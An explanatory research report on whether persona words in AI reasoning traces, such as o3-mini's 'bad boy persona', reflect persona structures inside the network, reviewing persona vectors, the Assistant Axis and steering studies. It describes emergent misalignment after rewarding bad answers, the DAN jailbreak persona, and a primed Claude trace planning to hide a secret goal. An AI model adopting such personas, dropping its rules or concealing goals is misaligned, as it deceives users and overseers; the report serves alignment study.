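# Persona Words in AI Reasoning Traces and Persona Structure in the Network

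## Reasoning traces, personas and the question between them

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers. This working is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and it often reads like someone thinking aloud, with a restatement of the problem, a plan, a few false starts and a check near the end. Occasionally a trace names a character. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reports that when OpenAI researchers rewarded o3-mini for bad answers, some of its traces mentioned a "bad boy persona".

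When such a line appears above a harmful answer, the model may have taken on a bad character, and the answer may have come from that character. But the line alone doesn't show this. The same network produced the line and the answer by the same process, and two outputs can appear together without one explaining the other.

A persona is a character with consistent traits that a language model can simulate. Persona vocabulary is wording in a reasoning trace that names or voices a role or character. Persona structure is a set of representations inside the network that encode a character's traits together and influence behaviour across many contexts. Persona vocabulary is visible in the trace, but finding persona structure requires measurements inside the network. How much the vocabulary reveals about the structure is an open question.

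### How a model comes to write a trace

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the result. If $x$ is the prompt, $r$ the trace and $y$ the answer, the probability of a full response is

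$$P(r, y \mid x) = \prod_t P(r_t \mid x, r_{<t}) \; \prod_t P(y_t \mid x, r, y_{<t})$$

where $r_{<t}$ means the trace tokens before position $t$. The trace appears among the conditions for every token of the answer, so it can affect the answer. Whether it does is a further matter, because the network may compute nearly the same answer probabilities for a great many different traces.

The software developer Armin Ronacher points out that reasoning traces "really are just text" that the model emits into a scratchpad. In OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models, a special marker opens an analysis channel, the model writes ordinary sentences in it, and further markers close it and open the channel for the final answer.

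The ability to write in character comes from pre-training, the first phase of training, in which the network learns to predict the next token of books, articles, code and forum threads. Predicting human text well requires some model of the humans in it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) illustrates this with a short story that a pre-trained network completed. Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he has been after the same job for months. In the finished story, David writes a lukewarm reference to protect his own ambitions. A network has to keep track of what David wants and what Linda does not know to continue the story sensibly.

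A pre-trained network can already serve as a crude assistant if developers give it a document formatted as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and have it predict the Assistant's next lines. Post-training then adjusts the network to make those lines more helpful and less harmful. According to the LessWrong post *What would it mean if assistants are privileged*, the network reads both sides of the conversation during post-training, but the training algorithm corrects it only on the Assistant's tokens.

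Reasoning models also go through reinforcement learning. The model samples many responses, a grader scores them, and the algorithm makes the tokens of high-scoring responses more probable. If the grader scores only the answer, the trace tokens are still rewarded along with it. A useful step and a needless phrase in the same response get the same reward, and the difference between them shows only over many responses. The score also carries little information. Wang and colleagues contrast the single number a grader returns with the much richer information in a set of written examples.

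Reasoning traces also have a recognisable voice. The LessWrong post describes an informal experiment in which Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight reasoning model, continued the *user's* side of a conversation. The continuations sometimes took on the style of a trace, with an opening like "Okay, so I need to" and the occasional "hmm", even though they were outside the markers that set thinking apart. The evidence is only a handful of samples from one model, but it suggests that the manner of a trace is partly a habit of style, which the network can produce where no problem needs solving.

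### Reading and changing what goes on inside

Activations are the numbers a network computes at each layer while it processes text. Most accounts focus on the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 paper from Anthropic, describes it as a shared memory, with one long list of numbers for each token position that every layer reads and updates. At the first layer, the list for the word "bank" holds little more than which word it is. Some layers later, it may also hold the fact that the text is about a river.

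A direction is a line in the space of activations along which some property varies. Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, find directions by subtraction. They have a model respond under an instruction such as "Respond like a strategic planner." and again under one that forbids planning, average the activations over each set of responses, and subtract:

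$$v = \bar{a}(Y^+) - \bar{a}(Y^-)$$

Suppose a layer had only two numbers, and their averages were (3, 1) with planning and (1, 1) without. The planning direction would be the difference, (2, 0), meaning that only the first number tracks planning. Real layers have thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property off activations. The simplest kind measures how far an activation $a$ lies along a direction $v$, computed as $\langle v, a\rangle / \lVert v \rVert$. In the toy layer, an activation of (2.5, 4) gets a planning score of 2.5. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) used probes for emotion and found that they worked as well on pre-trained models as on the versions tuned to follow instructions, which suggests that the emotional information was there before post-training. A successful probe shows that the information is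 present, but the network may not use it.

Steering tests whether the model uses a direction. Researchers add a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model writes, $a + \alpha v$, or subtract it, and watch what changes. Herrmann and colleagues did this with an "arbiter" direction, which stands for committing to a final answer. In one example, adding it in the fourth paragraph of a trace made the model settle on a solution and stop reasoning. In *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a plain-language account of the o3-mini work, OpenAI calls adding a single vector a "blunt instrument" and notes that steered responses are sometimes incoherent or break off.

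With contrasting prompts, researchers find only what they thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a very large set. The one Wang and colleagues trained for GPT-4o has 2.1 million features. Each feature has its own direction, and because it is active on few inputs, people can often name it from the texts that activate it. For instance, a feature might respond to sarcastic remarks, and Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which injecting such a feature made an AI assistant sarcastic.

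Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. For example, someone could run a model on a question with an instruction to answer as a pirate, then run it on the question alone, replacing the activations at one layer with those from the pirate run. If the model then answers like a pirate, the copied activations were enough to cause the change. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses a related technique that swaps the components of a single activation along two directions and leaves the rest of it unchanged.

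### The persona selection model

A February 2026 essay by Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the fullest statement of the view that personas explain how AI assistants behave. They do not claim that the idea is original. The essay distinguishes the Assistant, a character in a dialogue, from the AI assistant, the deployed system that produces the character's lines. People do not separate the two in ordinary speech.

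The formal statement has four parts. Pre-training gives the network a probability distribution over personas, including many candidate versions of the Assistant. Post-training updates the distribution, with each training example as evidence. The result is still a distribution, so the conversation at hand can shift it further. And the traits of the Assistant that the network ends up simulating largely determine what the AI assistant does. In the notation of probability, training on an output $y$ for an input $x$ works roughly like Bayes' rule:

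$$P(\text{persona} \mid x, y) \propto P(y \mid x, \text{persona}) \, P(\text{persona})$$

Emergent misalignment is the broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain its breadth by arguing that this training makes a malicious Assistant more probable in every context, not just in coding. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the Assistant starts with a 1 per cent probability of being malicious and a 99 per cent probability of being well-meaning, and that a malicious Assistant would write a certain piece of insecure code half the time, against 5 per cent for a well-meaning one. After training on one such example, the probability that the Assistant is malicious rises to 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.0495), or about 9 per cent.

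A commenter on the forum version of *the persona selection model* soon objected that its account would have explained the opposite result equally well. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so a model that stayed benign after such training would also have seemed to confirm it. One of the essay's authors replied that the training examples are far from ordinary carelessness (by the author's estimate, about a sixth consist of an unrequested command that opens a file to everyone) and that the relevant comparison is with the same model before training. The toy numbers partly support both sides, since the well-meaning character remains ten times as probable as the malicious one, but the malicious one is nine times as probable as it was before training. The reply settles the direction of the expected change, but the persona selection model cannot predict its size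 without independent estimates of the likelihoods.

Measurements of activations support the view more firmly because they do not depend on finding the best-fitting explanation afterwards. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for many characters and found the line along which the characters differ most. According to Anthropic's *assistant axis* post, they used 275 characters, from editor and jester to oracle and ghost, in three open-weight models. The Assistant lies at one extreme of that line, close to helpful professional types, and Marks and colleagues stress that the same line exists in the models before post-training. They also caution that representations left over from pre-training may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case current tools would overstate the continuity between pre-training and post-training.

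The essay leaves open how much of an AI assistant's behaviour the Assistant character explains, and lays out a range of positions. At one end is the "shoggoth" view, named after a monster from horror fiction. In this view, the network has its own aims and wears the Assistant as a mask, so knowing the character is not enough to predict the system. At the other end is the view that the network is a neutral engine that runs simulations, like an operating system, and that any goals in its output belong to the characters.

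The "router" lies between them. It is a simple mechanism, learned in post-training, that selects which persona to run. The authors' example is a network that can simulate Alice, who knows events through 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train it to deny all knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system deceives its users although neither character is lying. Both mechanisms give the same answers, so the answers alone can't show which one the network is using.

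The evidence on the range of positions is only suggestive. Given a bare request for a cat poem without the usual dialogue format, Claude Opus 4.6 continued it as a fragment of a computer file, much as a pure text predictor would, which is evidence against the network having steady aims of its own. Yet post-training also affects text outside the Assistant's turns. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a user's message in which a coin flip decides between a task the model tends to prefer and one it tends to avoid. It gave a probability of 88 per cent to the side of the coin that led to the preferred task and 1 per cent to the other. Over many variants, the pre-trained network typically split its probability about evenly. Beckman and Butlin's *Where is the Mind?* (2026) takes a middle position, on which the Assistant is a privileged persona with dedicated mechanisms and no longer one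 temporary role among many. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short summary of the essay, adds that longer and heavier post-training may make future models less persona-like.

In a brief discussion of reasoning traces, Marks and colleagues say it is unclear whether a network treats the trace as the Assistant's own thinking or as computation that helps the network simulate the Assistant. If the trace is the Assistant's thinking, a line about a bad boy persona is part of a character's inner speech. If it is computation, the line is closer to a note that a novelist makes before writing a scene. Neither option settles what causes the answer, because inner speech can have no effect on what a person does, and a novelist's note can determine how the scene goes.

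Marks and colleagues give an example of how misleading a trace can be. They began Claude Opus 4's trace with a half-sentence about taking care not to reveal a secret goal, and let the model continue. The model wrote that its goal was to make paperclips, a stock goal for runaway machines in writing about AI. It then planned how to keep this hidden, and its reply to the user was unremarkable. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that training gave Claude any such goal, and think it far more likely that the network filled in what an AI with a secret would want in a story. The example shows that a fluent confession of motive can come from fiction, but not how often a model tells such stories unprompted, since the experimenters wrote the opening.

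### Three readings of persona words

This section uses three letters to state the possibilities. P is a persona state, meaning that persona structure for some character is active in the network. W is the persona words in the trace. B is the behaviour to be explained, usually the final answer. An arrow from one letter to another means that changing the first, with everything else held fixed, would change the second.

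On the mediation reading, the diagram is W ← P → B. A persona state arises from training or from the prompt and produces both the words and the behaviour. The words are then evidence of that state, as a cough is evidence of an infection, and deleting them would leave the behaviour in place because P would still be active. Some training methods aim to have one persona produce both the trace and the answer. In *R$^2$A* (2026), a method for teaching a model a chosen persona, each training example shows a single "Accountable-Professional" character analysing a task, acting on it and writing the response.

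On the narration reading, something other than a persona, call it C, causes the behaviour (C → B), while the words come from learned storytelling. For example, reinforcement learning might have strengthened a narrow habit of recommending dangerous things, while the network also learned from human writing that people who give reckless advice tend to see themselves as reckless. C may also help to trigger the words, in which case words and behaviour would be correlated across thousands of traces even though no persona state caused either.

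A network can represent a character without being governed by it, just as a novelist can write a murderer without becoming one. A defender of the mediation reading can rightly say that a network must represent the idea of a "bad boy" to write the words, but this doesn't show that the persona governs the network. The Anthropic paper on verbalizable representations reports that when a post-trained model plays a character other than Claude, internal representations that mark the response as fictional become active. This suggests that a network can play a role while representing it as a role.

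On the self-conditioning reading, the persona words become input for every later token and change the behaviour either through a persona state (W → P → B) or directly (W → B). The path through P resembles what happens when a user asks for a character in the prompt, except that the model wrote the request itself. On the direct path, the answer follows something specific in the wording, perhaps a phrase about picking the riskiest option, without a general change of character. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that the content of a trace can influence an answer without the model acknowledging it afterwards. Under this reading, a persona line could be false as a description when the model writes it, with no such state active, and become true a few tokens later because the model wrote it.

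Herrmann and colleagues compared the persona in a trace's words with the persona in the activations for eight working roles, such as planner, explorer and verifier, which are simpler than full characters. Another model labelled each paragraph of a trace with a role, and the researchers ranked the same eight roles by how strongly the activations lay along each role's direction. The activations predicted the label better than a ranking by how common each role was on two of the four models, and worse on the other two. The test is imperfect, because a paragraph can include both planning and verifying, and the extracted directions may not be specific to their roles. Even so, such weak agreement is a reason to measure P and W separately.

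All three readings can also be true of the same trace. A model might first mention an edgy character out of storytelling habit, while no persona state is active. The mention becomes part of the input and activates P. P then produces more persona words and some of the recklessness in the answer. The rest comes from a habit instilled by reinforcement learning, which would have appeared even after a blank trace. In such a case, the useful questions are how much of B runs along each path and from which token onward. Researchers cannot answer them from a transcript, because all three diagrams are consistent with the same text. They need experiments that change the words and the activations independently.

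## What would count as a persona inside a network

Before researchers can change a persona state without changing the words, they need to know what one looks like in the activations and how it differs from a representation of a word, a tone or a genre.

Researchers have no agreed definition of a persona. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, note that researchers use "persona" interchangeably with "trait", "role" and "character", and they define it as any behavioural disposition that a short description can capture. *Where is the Mind?* defines a persona more strictly, as a stable profile of dispositions that recurs in different contexts and makes sense as a character with coherent beliefs, values and traits. The stricter definition suits this report, because a single disposition, such as a liking for exclamation marks, would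 explain very little about a harmful answer.

Persona structure meets four criteria. It links several traits, so that increasing cruelty also increases, say, dishonesty. It works in unrelated contexts, from tax advice to poetry. It changes behaviour when researchers steer with it. It has these effects even when nobody has named the character.

A representation of a word or topic fails the first criterion. Steering with a feature for heavy machinery puts machines into the text but leaves the speaker's values unchanged. A representation of genre fails it too. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) identifies components in Llama, an open-weight model, that are more active when the model writes a story than when it writes an explanation. These components could be equally active for a story about a saint and a story about a murderer.

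Steering alone is weak evidence, because almost any strong push changes the text. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) pushed a small model along 50 random directions at each of three layers. At the earliest layer, 36 of the 50 changed the output consistently enough to pass their steering test for real features. Steering can also change a text's manner along with its content, which a reader could easily mistake for a change of character. In an example from *When Steering Shifts Discourse* (2026), Google's Gemma model playfully agreed, without steering, to be reprogrammed to talk in riddles. With steering, it declined, and its reply was full of judgements about what was helpful, clear or fun.

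### Persona vectors

Most of the evidence on personas in activations comes from a method that Chen and colleagues published in *Persona Vectors* (2025). The method is a set procedure for subtracting average activations, starting from a short description of a trait. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) and Moskvoretskii and colleagues both describe the procedure, which goes as follows for the trait "evil".

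1. Write five pairs of system prompts, which are instructions that a model reads before the conversation starts. One prompt in each pair asks for evil behaviour and the other discourages it.
2. Ask 20 questions under every prompt, which gives 200 responses. One question is what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash. An evil response is to keep the cash and return the wallet empty.
3. Have another model, the judge, score each response from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and discard the responses that fail.
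4. Record the activations at one layer, average them over the tokens of each response, and then average over all the responses in each group.
5. Subtract one group's average from the other's, which gives the persona vector $v$.

The subtraction cancels whatever the two groups share, such as the questions and the grammar of an answer, and leaves every difference between them, including tone and word choice as well as malice. A persona vector can therefore contain much that is unrelated to a persona.

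To monitor a new response, researchers project its activations onto $v$, as with the probes described earlier. To steer, they add $v$ at every step of writing. Moskvoretskii and colleagues scale the push to the model they are steering:

$$h \leftarrow h + c \, \mu \, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Here $\mu$ is the typical length of an activation at that layer and $c$ is the strength. If $\mu$ is 50 and $c$ is 0.2, the push has length 10, whatever the length of $v$. Scaling by $\mu$ makes pushes comparable across models whose activations differ in size.

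Chen and colleagues extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination from two open-weight models, with supplementary vectors for optimism, impoliteness, apathy and humour. Adding a vector brought out its trait, and subtracting it suppressed the trait. The vectors also predicted how a model's personality would shift after fine-tuning, which is further training on a small dataset. Marks and colleagues stress that the same vectors respond to system prompts, to examples within a conversation and to training data. This is good evidence that the vectors meet the criterion of unrelated contexts, because three different causes act through the same direction.

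The evidence for binding is less clear. According to Marks and colleagues, the evil vector breaks down into finer features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories. But subtraction would have combined all three into one vector if the evil responses contained them, even if the network kept them separate. *Where is the Mind?* reports stronger evidence, which is that the vectors for different traits shift together during fine-tuning, although overlapping vectors will do this to some extent anyway.

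Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for the origin of these vectors in published pre-training snapshots of OLMo-3-7B. Vectors that could steer the finished chat model appeared within the first 0.22 per cent of pre-training. These early vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The evil vector reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while the humour vector had barely emerged by the end of pre-training. Post-training weakened some of these traits without creating new directions for them.

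*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) is a much wider survey, covering 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. It classes a trait as natural if the model already showed it strongly and steering added little, steerable if it was weak and steering strengthened it, and intractable if the method found no usable direction. All nine traits of a good working agent, such as resourcefulness, were natural in both models. Because steering adds little to natural traits, it is a poor way to detect a persona that a model already plays by default.

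The method failed to find an "evil" vector in gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write the evil examples. But a vector from a fine-tuned variant worked when Zeng and colleagues added it to the original model. The remaining refusals appeared in the reasoning trace. So the persona structure may be there even when this method finds no persona vector.

### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues applied a similar method to whole characters. For each of their 275 roles, a model answered 240 questions under five system prompts, and a judge kept the responses in which the model played the part. They averaged the activations from those responses to get a vector for each role, then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these vectors varied most.

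The leading direction was much the same in all three models, with bards and ghosts towards the end opposite the Assistant. Because a leading direction might mean something else in another model, Lu and colleagues recommend defining the Assistant Axis by subtraction:

$$v_{\text{Assistant}} = \bar{h}_{\text{default}} - \bar{h}_{\text{roles}}$$

The first term is the average activation when the model answers as itself, and the second is the average over the roles it fully played.

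Steering along this axis changes several things at once. When the researchers told Qwen 3 32B that it was a debugger and asked for its name, it said it was Qwen, a language model. When they steered it away from the Assistant, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years of experience. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose. The researchers hadn't asked for a human name or a career, so these changes are good evidence of binding.

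However, the axis measures distance from the Assistant, not which character the model has moved toward. An angel and a demon lie at similar distances from the Assistant, but the demon leads to more harmful answers. Across many roles, distance from the Assistant correlated only moderately with harmful behaviour in the next turn (0.39 to 0.52). If a model's activations moved away from the Assistant at the moment its trace mentioned a bad boy, this would show that the default character had weakened, but not that a bad boy had replaced it.

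The main evidence that the axis predates post-training is an experiment by Lu and colleagues. They extracted the axis from two finished models and used it to steer the pre-trained versions as they continued openings such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant made the continuations describe therapists and consultants more often and people with a religious purpose less often. The openings didn't mention an assistant, an AI or a character, so the experiment meets the fourth criterion. The researchers also found that the leading directions were nearly identical in the pre-trained and finished versions of Gemma 2 27B. This is weaker evidence, because both versions were given the same text, which the finished version had written.

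The axis also moves without any request to play a role. In simulated conversations, the models stayed close to the Assistant while they helped with code or writing, but drifted away when the user was in emotional distress or pressed them about their own nature. To stop the drift, Lu and colleagues put a floor under the projection:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\, 0)$$

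If $v$ has length 1 and the floor $\tau$ is 5, the formula leaves a projection of 7 unchanged and raises a projection of 3 to 5 by adding $2v$. This capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60 per cent on prompts that assign the model a harmful character, without lowering scores on tests of ability.

### One direction or a space of them

*Where is the Mind?* draws two main hypotheses from this work. One, the gateway hypothesis, is that a single direction can give access to a wide range of behaviour that the network already contains. Fine-tuning a model to answer a coding question with a command that deletes files can also change whom it would invite to dinner. That training can hardly have taught the model whom to invite, so the relevant dispositions must have been there already. A simple form of fine-tuning can amount to adding a constant vector to the activations, which is the same operation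 as steering.

The essay also points out that steering works best in a band of middle layers and hardly at all in late ones, as one would expect if the direction selects among later computations. But a direction added near the end of the network has few layers left to act through, whatever it represents. Danilov and colleagues left a late layer out of their study because steering there had little effect on the output.

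An experiment on preferences, reviewed in *Where is the Mind?*, provides better support. Researchers found a direction that tracks how much a model favours a task. In the ordinary Assistant, it was strongly active for creative writing and weakly active for writing a phishing email. In an evil persona, the same direction was strongly active for phishing. A change of tone probably would not reverse the model's ranking of tasks, so the persona here seems to affect the representations that its choices depend on.

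Under the persona-space hypothesis, a character is a combination of positions along several directions. Two characters might be equally helpful but differ in sarcasm, so measuring helpfulness alone would not distinguish them. The evidence is that a few directions capture most of the differences between roles. Lu and colleagues needed 4 directions in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama to explain 70 per cent of the variance among the role vectors. But each role vector is an average over many responses, which removes much of the variation within a role. In ordinary chats, the directions of persona space accounted for only 19 to 34 per cent of the variance in activations.

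Both hypotheses can be true, but they call for different measurements. One projection could detect a bad boy persona if it is a gateway. If the persona is a point in a space, researchers would need several readings at once, because the same projection might not distinguish it from a teenager or hacker persona.

Traits don't always combine as freely as the idea of a space suggests. Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B with every pair from a set of 19 traits. Two steerable traits sometimes destroyed each other's effect, but this never happened in pairs that included one of the model's default traits. The researchers applied both vectors at full strength, so some of these failures may have occurred only because the combined push was too large. Izawa and colleagues found that coherence collapses quickly even under a single strong push towards an extreme trait.

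The essay also suggests, more speculatively, that persona space contains regions that a model tends to settle in and resists leaving. One candidate is a character that claims to be conscious, into which some long conversations drift. The researchers tested this character in a small experiment that used the numbers a model stores for every earlier token and uses as it writes. They took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had drifted into the character and shifted the stored numbers for only the model's own past turns towards the Assistant, leaving the transcript unchanged. They then asked the model who it was, ten times with the edit and ten times without. It always called itself a language model with the edit and a "ghost in the machine" without it. This result is preliminary because it comes from one model and one conversation, but it shows a persona state changing without any change to the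 earlier words.

### Playing a character and telling a story about one

Danilov and colleagues come closest to measuring the difference between enacting a character and narrating one. They had Gemma 3 4B, a small chat model, answer emotional messages as itself, answer them as one of four characters (a janitor in a CD store, an English teacher, a factory robot or a dog named Poppy), and write short stories in which a character expresses an emotion. They then used a sparse autoencoder to break down the model's activations at the tokens where one speaker's turn ends and the next begins, and at the words "you" and "I".

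The researchers identified features by steering. Six of the features gave other speakers habits typical of the Assistant, such as offering help, comforting the user or asking if there were more questions. The researchers then counted how often each feature was active, which they call its density. They repeated the work on Llama 3.1 8B with a separately trained autoencoder.

| Share of samples with the feature active | As itself | Playing a character | Writing a story |
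|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant-trait features, Gemma (average) | 81.8% | 56.6% | at most 2.2% |
| Assistant trait and identity features, Llama (average) | 74.2% | 56.4% | at most 0.1% |
| Main immersion feature, Gemma | 4.3% | 45–100% | 100% |
| Immersion feature, Llama | 0% | 99.8–100% | 100% |

On these figures, a character the model plays is the Assistant with additions. Many of the Assistant's features stay active when the model plays the dog or the janitor, but almost none do for characters in stories. Individual features varied widely around the roleplay average, though. One feature, for validating the user's feelings, was active in at least 99.5 per cent of samples for the Assistant and all four characters, so others must have been active much less often.

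Danilov and colleagues use "immersion" for text that the model writes from inside a character or story. When they suppressed the immersion features, the model would describe how it might play a part instead of playing it. The features are active in both roleplay and stories, so they distinguish the detached Assistant from those two settings but don't distinguish enacting a character from narrating one.

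That leaves the Assistant-trait features as the possible measure, but the contrast between roleplay and stories has a simpler explanation. Most of these features concern how to treat a user. In the roleplay samples, a user has just said something emotional and expects a response, whereas in the story samples the user has asked for a piece of writing and doesn't need comforting. The features may simply distinguish talking with someone from writing a piece for them. The study deliberately used different characters in the stories and the roleplay. A fairer comparison would have the same character console the same person, once in the model's own voice and once in a story.

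Other work suggests that a model represents a trait similarly whether it plays a character with that trait or describes one. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) describes research on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which the directions for the current speaker's emotions overlapped with directions taken from third-person stories. Pre-trained models do not reliably follow instructions, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues had to use narration to extract vectors from them. They described someone called Alex who intends to cause harm, and asked what Alex would do with the wallet. The vectors from Alex's story made the finished chat model's own answers more evil.

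Fictional characters can also have lasting effects on a model through training. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories about people, including 100 in which a helpful person gives subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The resulting Assistant gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite one. When all the training stories were harmless, the figure for rude users was 0.9 per cent. The Assistant also took on traits more readily from characters that resembled it. These results show that what the network learns about fictional people can carry over to the character it plays, though they don't show that the Assistant is active while the model is writing a story.

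A trait direction could be active while a model writes "bad boy persona" whether the model is enacting the persona or narrating it. Features for the Assistant's habits would not show which it is doing either, because a reasoning trace is neither a reply to a user nor a story that somebody asked for, and no one knows how often these features are normally active in one.

*Where is the Mind?* offers another test, based on how much of the model a role changes. In experiments the essay reviews, models imitated Charles Darwin convincingly while their internal representations of what is true stayed largely intact. A helpful assistant playing Voldemort still refused harmful requests, but a model in which researchers had induced the character more deeply did not, so the character determined behavior only in the second model.

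### Sarcasm without a sarcastic character

Suppose a model answers every question sarcastically, but its advice is accurate and it refuses the same requests it otherwise would. A sarcasm direction in this model would pass three of the four criteria. It would work for questions about both plumbing and poetry, steering would change how sarcastic the answers are, and nobody would have to mention a sarcastic person. It would fail the binding criterion because only the style changes.

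Real sarcasm directions are harder to classify. Zeng and colleagues found that sarcasm was easy to steer in both of their models, even though several personality traits that were easy to steer in Qwen were hard to steer in gpt-oss-20b. This is consistent with sarcasm being a surface style separate from character. But Wang and colleagues found several sarcasm features in GPT-4o, including one for a sarcastic tone in reported speech and one for sarcasm in fiction. They thought the top three related to acting consistently as a sarcastic character. These features were also among the ten strongest for steering the model towards misaligned answers, as was the "toxic persona" feature.

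The link with misalignment looks like binding, but sarcasm can also produce it if a judge scores answers by their literal content. "Sure, text while you drive, what could go wrong?" is a warning when heard as sarcasm but dangerous advice when taken literally, so a style alone can look like a malicious character.

In each of two models, Izawa and colleagues traced six traits, including evil, sycophancy and humour, to a single set of three attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. They call these "Style Modulation Heads" because the heads mainly affect style and have little effect on facts or on following instructions. What the literature calls persona vectors may largely be vectors for style, or character and style may share a last stage of processing, since a character has to be expressed in some style. For most traits, steering barely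 changed scores on a test of general knowledge, but this doesn't show which explanation is right, because a model's character could change without changing what it knows.

Features for tone also help make up characters. Danilov and colleagues found a "childlike" tone in the dog and a "gritty" tone in the janitor, and nearly all of the tone features also had a consistent effect on the Assistant. A tone can therefore be part of persona structure in one case and stand alone in another. To tell which, researchers could measure behaviour that can't express tone, such as a choice between two options, a sum of money or the name of a file to delete. If steering for sarcasm also made a model choose the option that hurts the user, across many unrelated tasks, the direction would represent more than a style. The difference between a tone and a persona is a matter of degree, because in human writing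 every tone is more common among some kinds of people than others.

### Features that people can recognise

All of this evidence is open to the objection that features inherited from pre-training may be easier to interpret than newer ones. Marks and colleagues compare this to the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where it is easiest to look. Inherited features come from human writing, which is full of characters, so this bias would make an account based on personas seem better supported than it is.

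Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the features behind some behaviour are inherited and half are new. If researchers can interpret 90 per cent of the inherited features but only 30 per cent of the new ones, 75 per cent of the features they can interpret will be inherited, although the true share is 50 per cent.

The methods in this section favour what people can name. Researchers have to describe a trait before they can find its persona vector. Lu and colleagues used a language model to help draw up their list of roles, so it contains only characters that have names. Danilov and colleagues began with almost 70,000 features across three layers and kept 529. Among other conditions, they kept a feature only if a judge could describe a consistent effect of steering with it. That condition could easily exclude a mechanism from reinforcement learning that has no counterpart in human writing,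 such as a habit of producing whatever a particular grader rewards.

The objection weakens any claim about how much of a model's behaviour personas explain, because a cause that nobody can name could also affect that behaviour. It doesn't weaken the experiments in which steering with a persona direction changed behaviour, since those directions have effects however people found them. Capping gives a rough idea of how much personas may leave unexplained. It kept the model's activations close to the Assistant's usual range and removed nearly 60 per cent of the harmful responses. The remaining 40 per cent or so may come from harmful characters that the cap failed to hold back, or from something that isn't a character.

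## From a "bad boy persona" in the text to a persona in the mechanism

The best-known evidence that persona words point to persona structure comes from Wang and colleagues, who released their study in June 2025 and published it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. The study has two halves. In one, the researchers read the traces of o3-mini after rewarding it for bad answers. In the other, they looked for the cause of emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, a model that writes no trace. To get from the "bad boy persona" in o3-mini's text to a persona in the mechanism, a reader has to accept four premises:

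1. Models rewarded for bad answers name other personas more often than models rewarded for good ones.
2. A trace that names a persona reports what shapes the answer.
3. What shapes the answer is a character and not just a style.
4. That character is the thing the feature analysis found.

Each of these could be true without the next.

### What o3-mini wrote

The researchers used reinforcement learning to train o3-mini and a "helpful-only" version that OpenAI had made without safety data. They worked in four domains: code, health, law and car maintenance. In each, one grader rewarded accurate answers and another rewarded inaccurate ones. The models rewarded for inaccuracy became broadly misaligned as training went on, and the effect was much stronger in the helpful-only models. They also became less coherent, so the researchers tested the latest saved copy that gave fewer than 5 per cent incoherent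 answers, or 15 per cent on a looser definition.

To count persona words, an o3-mini judge labeled each whole trace yes or no for whether it referred to a persona other than ChatGPT. The models rewarded for bad advice produced such references on substantially more prompts than the models rewarded for good advice, and more often than the original o3-mini. The names included "AntiGPT", "DAN" and an "edgy persona". DAN stands for "Do Anything Now" and comes from a prompt people paste into chatbots to make them drop their rules. The "bad boy" line came from the helpful-only version, after training that rewarded insecure code.

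The models rewarded for good advice went through the same kind of training, so reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain the difference. This is good evidence that bad rewards lead to more persona words, at least in this family of models. But a yes from the judge can mean that the trace contains a decision to answer as a persona such as DAN, or only that it mentions the idea and rejects it. The comparison is also between whole models, so it doesn't show that, within one model, traces that name a persona lead to worse answers than traces that don't.

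The original o3-mini often invoked its role as ChatGPT when it considered how to respond. The model therefore already wrote about roles, and the new training changed which role it sometimes named. A change in the network's representation of who is speaking could produce this. The model could also have a habit of opening with a role and choosing a name that fits the answer it is about to give, and the web contains many names for a chatbot that misbehaves.

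### Whether the words report a cause

In its plain-language summary, OpenAI describes the retrained model as one that occasionally "misremembers" its role. This wording assumes that the model holds some belief about its role and that the trace reflects that belief. The experiment doesn't test either assumption. Testing them would require deleting persona lines to see whether the answers improved, or adding them to the original model's traces to see whether the answers got worse.

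Reinforcement learning also makes the count of mentions harder to interpret, because it rewards the trace along with the answer. If writing "bad boy persona" made a bad answer more likely, the grader's rewards for bad answers would make the phrase more common, even if no persona state had produced it.

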